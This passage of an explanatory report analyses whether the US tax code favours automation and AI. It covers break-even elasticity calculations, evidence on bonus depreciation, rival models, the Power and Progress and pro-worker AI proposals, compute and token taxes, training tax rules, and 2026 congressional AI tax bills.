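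The wealth tax studies estimate an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.65 over four to eight years. One of them also derives long-run values for Denmark, which are 0.58 for the wealthy and 1.15 for the very wealthy if savers earn 5 percent after tax, and 1 and 1.9 if they earn 7 percent. These taxes fall on residents, so the studies provide little information about how foreign investors would respond to a higher tax on machines in the United States, and they do not resolve Katz's concern about mobile capital.

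The optimal tax formulas imply a break-even value for the elasticity. The system is biased against labor if raising one more dollar costs more through the labor tax than through the capital tax:

[τl/(1 − τl) + w] / [1/εl − τl/(1 − τl)] > [τk/(1 − τk)] / [1/εk − τk/(1 − τk)]

With a labor tax of 25.5 percent, a labor elasticity of 0.7 and a labor wedge of 0.15, the left side is 0.453. At a capital tax of 10 percent, the right side is also 0.453 when 1/εk = 0.111 + 0.111/0.453 = 0.356, so the break-even elasticity is about 2.8. Hall suggested in the discussion that the best capital tax was around 10 percent, which matches this value. He also mentioned an infinite elasticity, which would make the best rate zero.

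The table shows the calculation repeated under other assumptions. Its figures follow from the paper's condition but are not results from the paper. The bias against labor disappears above each value.

| Assumptions | Break-even elasticity, 10% capital tax | Break-even elasticity, 5% capital tax |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's baseline | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| No labor wedge | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Capital wedge of 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
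| Labor elasticity of 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Labor elasticity of 0.3 and capital wedge of 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A capital wedge, the counterpart of the labor wedge, is a market failure that keeps investment too low even without taxes. For example, a bank that cannot judge a small manufacturer's plans may refuse a loan for a machine that is worth buying. Zwick objected that the paper assumes there are no such problems, although economists have studied them for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that there is no simple way to measure the wedge, and that the tax deduction for interest already makes up for it. When they added a capital wedge as large as the labor wedge, the employment and welfare gains from optimal taxes fell by about half, which would leave gains of roughly 2 percent in employment and 0.2 percent in welfare.

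Katz also argued that workers have lost bargaining power in recent decades, which would have made the labor wedge smaller. This objection matters less than the others, because removing the wedge altogether lowers the break-even elasticity only from 2.8 to 2.2.

The paper's main robustness checks go no higher than a capital elasticity of 1, where the bias remains. At an elasticity of 2, raising one more dollar from capital would cost 29 cents instead of 8, compared with 45 cents for labor. That would close more than half of the gap, but the bias would remain.

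The result is most fragile when several assumptions change together. With a labor elasticity of 0.3 and an equal capital wedge, the bias disappears at a capital elasticity of 0.6, just below the value that Acemoglu and colleagues chose. But 0.3 is low. It is close to the estimate for changes in hours among people who already have jobs, which leaves out people who enter or leave work. Including them raises the labor elasticity to between 0.46 and 0.76.

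### What bonus depreciation did to jobs

In the discussion at Brookings, the economist Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper had no direct evidence that taxes affect automation. He expected tax rates to differ enough between countries and industries to test for an effect. Most research on bonus depreciation measures investment and employment rather than automation.

Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato (2020) compared US counties with different exposure to bonus depreciation. As Acemoglu and colleagues summarize the results, employment rose 2 percent and investment rose 3.3 percent in counties at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 25th, with no change in wages. The comparison does not measure the national effect, because some of the jobs may have come from other counties. It also does not measure automation, because it does not track which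 tasks the new equipment took over.

Other studies had similar results. Zwick and James Mahon found in 2017 that firms that bought more equipment because of the bonus also spent more on wages. Ohrn's 2019 study of state depreciation rules found no fall in employment. In a 2021 study of manufacturing plants, Mark Curtis and colleagues found that the bonus raised investment and employment, but not wages or productivity. Based on the evidence available in 2020, Zwick suggests that equipment and workers may be complements, meaning that firms that buy more machines also need more workers.

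These findings are evidence that bonus depreciation did not reduce total employment, but the 2020 paper does not claim that it did. In the paper's model, the capital tax cuts also raise employment, but by less than a payroll tax cut of the same cost. None of these studies compares the two policies.

Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang (2019) came closest to measuring displacement. According to Zwick, they found that firms that bought more equipment in response to depreciation incentives employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Automating routine work would have this effect, but moving into more technical products could too, so the evidence is indirect. The 2020 model cannot reproduce the pattern because it has only one kind of worker.

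Katz cites French research on automation, though not on taxes, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. They found that automation raised employment, even for less-skilled workers, in industries that faced foreign competition, but not in other industries. If the same is true in the United States, a tax on marginal automation could reduce employment in exporting industries, where firms that do not automate may lose sales to foreign rivals. The 2020 model leaves out this competition.

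### Models that reach a different best tax

Ryota Nakatani and Hiroaki Miyamoto find in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) that the best robot tax in their baseline is zero. Their model of the US economy has skilled workers, unskilled workers and capitalists. The capitalists make up 1 percent of the population and do all the saving. In the model, robots and AI become 50 percent more productive and replace some unskilled labor. Nakatani and Miyamoto then change one tax at a time, give any extra revenue to unskilled workers, and compare welfare once the economy has fully adjusted.

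| Tax | Best rate | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | 0% | none |
| Capital income tax | 3.6% | 0.01% |
| Tax on unskilled wages | 14.3%, down from 18.4% | 0.27% |
| Consumption tax | 66.8%, up from 5.5% | 9.19% |

Much of the difference from the 2020 paper comes from how people save. The capitalists in this model invest until their after-tax return equals a fixed rate of about 6 percent. If the government taxes robots, capitalists reduce their holdings of robots until the return recovers, so the long-run supply of capital is infinitely elastic, as in the case Hall described. The model also has no labor wedge, so the government has no reason to raise employment beyond what workers choose at their after-tax wage.

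Nakatani and Miyamoto also study a different tax from the one proposed in 2020. Theirs applies to all automation capital, including robots that do their work far more cheaply than people could, and Acemoglu and colleagues advise against such a tax too. The result of zero is therefore evidence against a general robot tax, and against higher capital taxes if capital really is that elastic, but it does not test the 2020 proposal.

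The best robot tax rises when machines can replace unskilled workers more easily. The baseline elasticity of substitution between them is 1.9, and if it were 20, the best rate would approach 10 percent. Faster progress has a smaller effect. If automation capital becomes three times as productive, the best rate is 1 percent.

Some results have also proved unstable. In a version from April 2026, Nakatani and Miyamoto found that the best capital income tax was zero and that the government should cut the consumption tax. By July, they found that it should instead raise the consumption tax to 66.8 percent, which lowers output by about a fifth. They caution against reading that rate as a literal recommendation. The best robot tax is zero in both versions.

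Concern about inequality can justify a temporary tax on robots. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, revised in 2020, study workers who chose routine occupations before automation became cheap and can no longer switch. They find that the government should tax robots only until these workers retire, since younger people can choose other occupations. This tax would protect that generation, whereas the tax in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) is meant to raise total employment, and that paper's model has no inequality between workers.

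*The AI Layoff Trap* supports a tax on automation without assuming that the tax code is biased. Suppose ten equal firms share a market, and one firm's layoffs cost the group $100 in profit because the displaced workers buy less. That firm loses only $10 of this, so it automates if that saves it $30, although the ten firms together end up $70 worse off. More competition can make the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss. The argument depends on how long displaced workers go without comparable pay. If they quickly find similar jobs, they keep spending and the reason for the tax largely disappears.

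## Tax proposals for steering AI, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, presented the tax argument to a general audience in *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and wages over a thousand years. They argue that new technology raises most people's pay only when it creates work as well as automating it, and workers have enough power to claim part of the gains. They also argue that the people who control technology's development choose its direction.

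Acemoglu summarized the historical case in *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, an Equitable Growth interview given shortly before the book came out. During the first 80 or 90 years of the Industrial Revolution, British workers' real incomes rose little and they worked longer hours. Their pay rose later, after democratic reforms, labor unions and a turn toward technology that made workers more productive. For three decades after the Second World War, rich countries automated quickly but also created many new tasks for people. Since about 1980, in his account, automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks and workers have lost bargaining power.

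The economics blogger Noah Smith disputes this history in Noahpinion's *Book review*, published nine months after the book. He thinks wages grew slowly in both periods because productivity did. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that British real wages rose about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose about 16 percent. If Smith is right, faster productivity growth would raise wages more than changing the kind of technology would. But the tax proposals do not depend entirely on the history, because the gap between taxes on labor and equipment exists whether or not he is right.

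### The book's proposals

The table sorts the main tax and subsidy ideas by the decision they affect.

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Cut payroll taxes sharply or end them | A firm's choice between a worker and a machine |
| End favorable depreciation rules | A firm's choice to buy a machine |
| Tax support for training | A firm's choice to retrain staff |
| Subsidies for technology that complements workers | A developer's choice of what to build, and a firm's choice of what to adopt |
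| Tax on digital advertising | A developer's choice of business model |
| Wealth tax | Who keeps the income |

The effect of a payroll tax cut on a firm's choice between a worker and a machine depends on who bears the tax. For example, a worker with a $50,000 salary costs the firm $53,825 a year, because the employer's half of the payroll tax adds 7.65 percent, or $3,825. If a machine that does the same job costs $52,000 a year, the firm buys the machine.

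If Congress abolished the employer's half and the salary stayed at $50,000, the firm would get the whole benefit. The worker would become $2,000 cheaper than the machine and keep the job. But if workers had been bearing the tax through lower pay, competition for staff would eventually raise the salary to $53,825, leaving the firm's cost unchanged, and it would still buy the machine. The worker keeps the job only if the firm retains more than about 48 percent of the tax saving. Economists generally assume that workers bear most of the payroll tax, so abolishing the employer's half would save fewer jobs of this kind than if firms kept the full $3,825, although higher take-home pay would still draw more people into work.

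Ending full expensing would instead raise the cost of the machine. For an equity-financed machine with a ten-year tax life, returning to the ordinary depreciation schedule would add about 3.7 percent to its yearly cost at the current corporate rate of 21 percent. The $52,000 machine would then cost about $53,900 a year, and the firm would keep the worker regardless of who bears the payroll tax. The two measures should be combined because, in the 2020 model, raising only the equipment tax reduces employment.

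Acemoglu and Johnson want the advertising tax to make other ways of earning money more attractive to companies that rely on advertising, which profit from collecting data and holding users' attention. The tax would affect automation indirectly. A wealth tax would reduce the fortunes of people who own successful technology companies but, as argued in the 2020 paper, would probably do little to limit automation.

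The book backs away from the automation tax that Acemoglu had proposed three years earlier. It calls such taxes "currently not practical" because officials would struggle to distinguish automation from other uses of digital technology.

### Choosing technologies in advance

The proposed subsidies face the same difficulty. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the government could subsidize the use and development of technologies that raise the labor share, which is the share of value added that goes to workers. Smith objects that nobody can know whether a technology will do this before it exists. He points out that some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. Even with full information, the labor share is an imperfect target, because the policy that raised it most in the 2020 model was not the best for welfare.

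Smith adds that experts disagree about the effects of machines already in use. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the United States, but Smith lists six other studies in which robots or related technologies increased employment, including research on firms in Canada, Spain and Finland. Studies of individual firms cannot settle the question, because a firm that buys robots may grow by taking customers from rivals, which then lay off workers. But these studies still make it hard to believe that a panel of officials could reliably sort helpful inventions from harmful ones.

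Smith also found no example in the book of a government or union that got a company to develop a different technology. In the interview, Acemoglu mentioned the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which accepted shipping containers on the US West Coast and won a reorganization of work that led to more jobs and higher pay. That is a good example of workers influencing how ports used a technology, but Smith had asked for an example of someone influencing what engineers invented.

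Smith would rather raise workers' incomes through collective bargaining and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. Firms would receive the subsidy for employing people, so officials would not need to evaluate their machines. Such a subsidy, funded this way, is very close to cutting payroll taxes and raising taxes on capital. His objection therefore applies strongly to subsidies for particular technologies and to an automation tax, but hardly at all to bringing the tax rates on labor and capital closer together.

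### The pro-worker AI papers

*Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, September 2023) recommends five federal policies, beginning with equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms. It also calls for limits on workplace surveillance, more funding for research on technology that complements people, and a center of AI expertise within the government. The center's experts would advise on whether tools advertised as helping workers were suitable for public education and health programs. Judging a product that a school might buy is a narrower and easier task than predicting the effects of an invention, though the experts could still be wrong.

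Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, go further toward Smith's position. They concede that it is "challenging to target human-complementary work in the abstract" and propose starting with health care and education, where the government already pays much of the cost. Public insurance covered 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money pays for 92 percent of primary and secondary education. They also suggest prizes, with officials setting a goal and developers competing to meet it.

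Their evidence that this can work includes a 2009 law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that did not. Adoption rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. The example supports the claim that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it is weaker evidence that officials can pick technologies that help workers, because the law aimed to spread electronic records regardless of their effect on hospital jobs. The economist Joshua Gans criticized the paper soon after it appeared. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) draws on his critique to argue that a technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for this kind of planning.

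Tax reform is one of nine policies in the 2026 paper and takes up only one paragraph because the paper attributes excessive automation to other causes as well. Managers may automate to weaken a union or to avoid paying wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. Developers build what they expect firms to buy, and leading AI companies already have the staff and sales channels for automation software. Many in the field also regard machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal. Equal tax rates would remove one reason to automate and, by reducing demand, one reason to develop automation software, but the other reasons would remain. The MIT Stone Center also describes correcting the tax bias as necessary but not sufficient to redirect AI.

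The three economists also judge that AI is not ready to automate most expert work and will be more useful as a collaborator. This matters for the tax proposals because if AI becomes far cheaper than people at most tasks, a tax difference of a few percent will change few decisions.

### Subscriptions and servers

The 2020 estimates are for equipment and software that firms own, but many firms rent AI. They pay a provider by the month or by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. They deduct these payments as a business expense in the year they make them, just as they deduct wages. But as the labor law blog OnLabor points out, firms owe payroll tax on their staff and not on their AI.

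The owner of the servers, such as a cloud company, claims the depreciation deduction. Its customers benefit only if it passes on some of the saving through lower prices. An owner also needs taxable profits to use the deduction right away. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That figure includes tax breaks other than depreciation, and part of it only postpones tax. An unprofitable AI company can still benefit from the deduction by renting servers from a profitable company.

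A rough calculation suggests that the depreciation rules matter less for rented AI than for factory machinery. Computers have a five-year tax life, so deductions on the ordinary schedule are worth about 93 cents per dollar invested, at the interest rate used earlier. At a corporate rate of 21 percent, losing full expensing would raise the yearly cost of a server by about 2 percent. If an AI subscription costs $52,000, servers account for half of that, and the provider passes on the whole increase, the price would rise to about $52,500. That is still below the $53,825 cost of the worker in the earlier example. The payroll tax accounts for more of the difference.

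Estimates also suggest that Senator Mark Warner's proposal to deny bonus depreciation would have a small effect. The Tax Foundation estimates that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run economic growth by less than 0.05 percent. The interest deduction adds a further advantage. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) describes it as a subsidy for debt-financed data centers that also raises financial risks.

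### How a compute tax differs from an automation tax

In 2026 Johnson supported a much broader tax, on the computing resources behind AI. Michel quotes him in the *Wall Street Journal* calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, separates a tax on the stock of chips and data centers from a tax on their use, for example on each hour that a processor runs. A token tax resembles a tax on use.

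A compute tax depends on how much computing a firm uses, while the automation tax of 2020 depends on whether people could do the task nearly as well. The pro-worker AI paper describes two hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. The Automator gives untrained staff instructions, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The Assistant helps trained mechanics diagnose faults and learn from difficult cases. If both tools use the same amount of computing, the airline owes the same compute tax whichever one it uses.

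Suppose each tool costs an airline $10,000 a year, all of it for computing, and the government taxes computing at 10 percent. The table compares this tax with the 2020 automation tax of 10.15 percent for three possible purchases.

| Tool and its yearly value to the airline | With a compute tax | With an automation tax |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that makes a mechanic's work worth $10,500 more | Airline does not buy it | Airline buys it |
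| Automator that replaces $10,500 of labor | Airline does not buy it | Airline does not buy it |
| Automator that replaces $40,000 of labor | Airline buys it | Airline buys it |

Both taxes prevent the so-so automation in the second row but allow the large saving in the third. The compute tax also stops the airline from buying a tool that helps its mechanics. But under a compute tax, officials would not have to decide which tools automate work, the problem that led Acemoglu and Johnson to call automation taxes impractical. The compute tax would also raise revenue, whereas nobody pays the automation tax in the 2020 model.

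Michel objects that a compute tax falls on a production input. A software company would pay it and raise its prices to a hospital, which might pay the tax again on its own AI before charging patients. The final burden would depend on how many stages of production used AI. He also argues that the tax base is too small, since one optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year, and even taking all of it would not cover the federal deficit. The small base is a strong argument against relying on a compute tax to fund the government. It has little bearing on a low tax meant to discourage automation, though the objection about inputs still applies.

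In *Future tax policy*, which draws on a paper with Lee Lockwood, Korinek (2026) recommends distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI capital that firms use in production. Taxing only consumer services would avoid the problem Michel raises with taxing inputs. But it would not change a firm's choice between AI and a worker, so it would not achieve Johnson's goal of slowing automation.

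Token taxes also have a practical problem. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes someone who doubts that tax authorities could identify a single token. Developers decide how their models divide text, so a company could use longer tokens and owe less tax for the same work.

### Treating training like equipment

Some opponents of new AI taxes support another part of the book's program, better tax treatment of training. *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* (Sharfuddin 2025), published by the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that firms can write off a robot at once but face six restrictions when they pay for workers' education. The rules disfavor courses that prepare someone for a new occupation or teach the minimum qualifications for a current one. Tax-free education benefits are capped at $5,250 per worker, a limit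 Congress set in 1986 that would be about $15,500 if it had kept up with prices. Other rules limit benefits for owners and highly paid staff. About 84 percent of US businesses have no employees besides their owners, so the limit on owners excludes most businesses from these programs. Sharfuddin would remove all these limits and let firms expense job-related training in full.

Suppose a manufacturer pays $15,000 to retrain an inspector as a robot technician. It can generally deduct the cost as part of her pay, but $9,750 is above the cap. If her income tax rate is 10 percent, she and the firm together owe almost $2,500 in income and payroll taxes on that $9,750. Buying a $15,000 robot triggers neither tax. Because firms can already deduct most pay immediately, lifting the cap and the restriction on new occupations would probably do more to encourage retraining than full expensing would.

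The evidence that firms would respond is mixed. Sharfuddin cites a 2004 study by Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek of an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Training was 15 to 20 percent more common just above the age limit, but largely because firms changed whom they trained and when. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the Tax Foundation, Muresianu also rejects special AI taxes while supporting reform of the tax treatment of training.

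### Congress in 2026

Before the midterm elections, several Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders proposed taxes on AI. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter and lists ideas from token taxes to a tax on data centers' energy use. By October, Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur had surveyed the proposals in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). Ramzanali listed 34 options that month. Ten fall on data centers and only four on employers that automate: a robot tax, equal taxation of labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers.

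Representative Greg Casar makes an argument similar to the 2020 paper's for his AI Tax and Work Protection Act. He says the tax system rewards firms for automating jobs because it taxes wages but not AI. His bill would tax AI providers, with a higher rate for use by large corporations. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In the earlier example, a tax of about 3.5 percent would make the $52,000 subscription as expensive as the worker if the provider passed it on in full. A tax at that rate would not save the job if the subscription cost $20,000.

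Other proposals mainly concern who receives the income from AI. Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would distribute money directly to Americans or as Congress decides, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. He has called for the government to acquire half the equity in AI companies. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centers and adding an excise tax to help affected workers and communities. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to adopt before deciding what they want it to achieve.

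Republican support was uncertain. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026) reports that President Trump wanted AI companies to give something back to the public and that Senator Josh Hawley was open to taxing them. But in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* (Leddy), an expert at the accounting firm PwC describes congressional Republicans as largely quiet on the subject.

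Congress does not appear to have passed any of these AI taxes, or the Mercatus training plan, by early December 2026. On November 19, Pomerleau (2026) was still responding to claims that the federal government subsidizes data centers, in *Does the Federal Tax Code Single Out AI for Special Treatment?* The main federal change since *Power and Progress* came out was the 2025 tax law, which went against the book's advice by making full expensing of equipment permanent and leaving the payroll tax in place.
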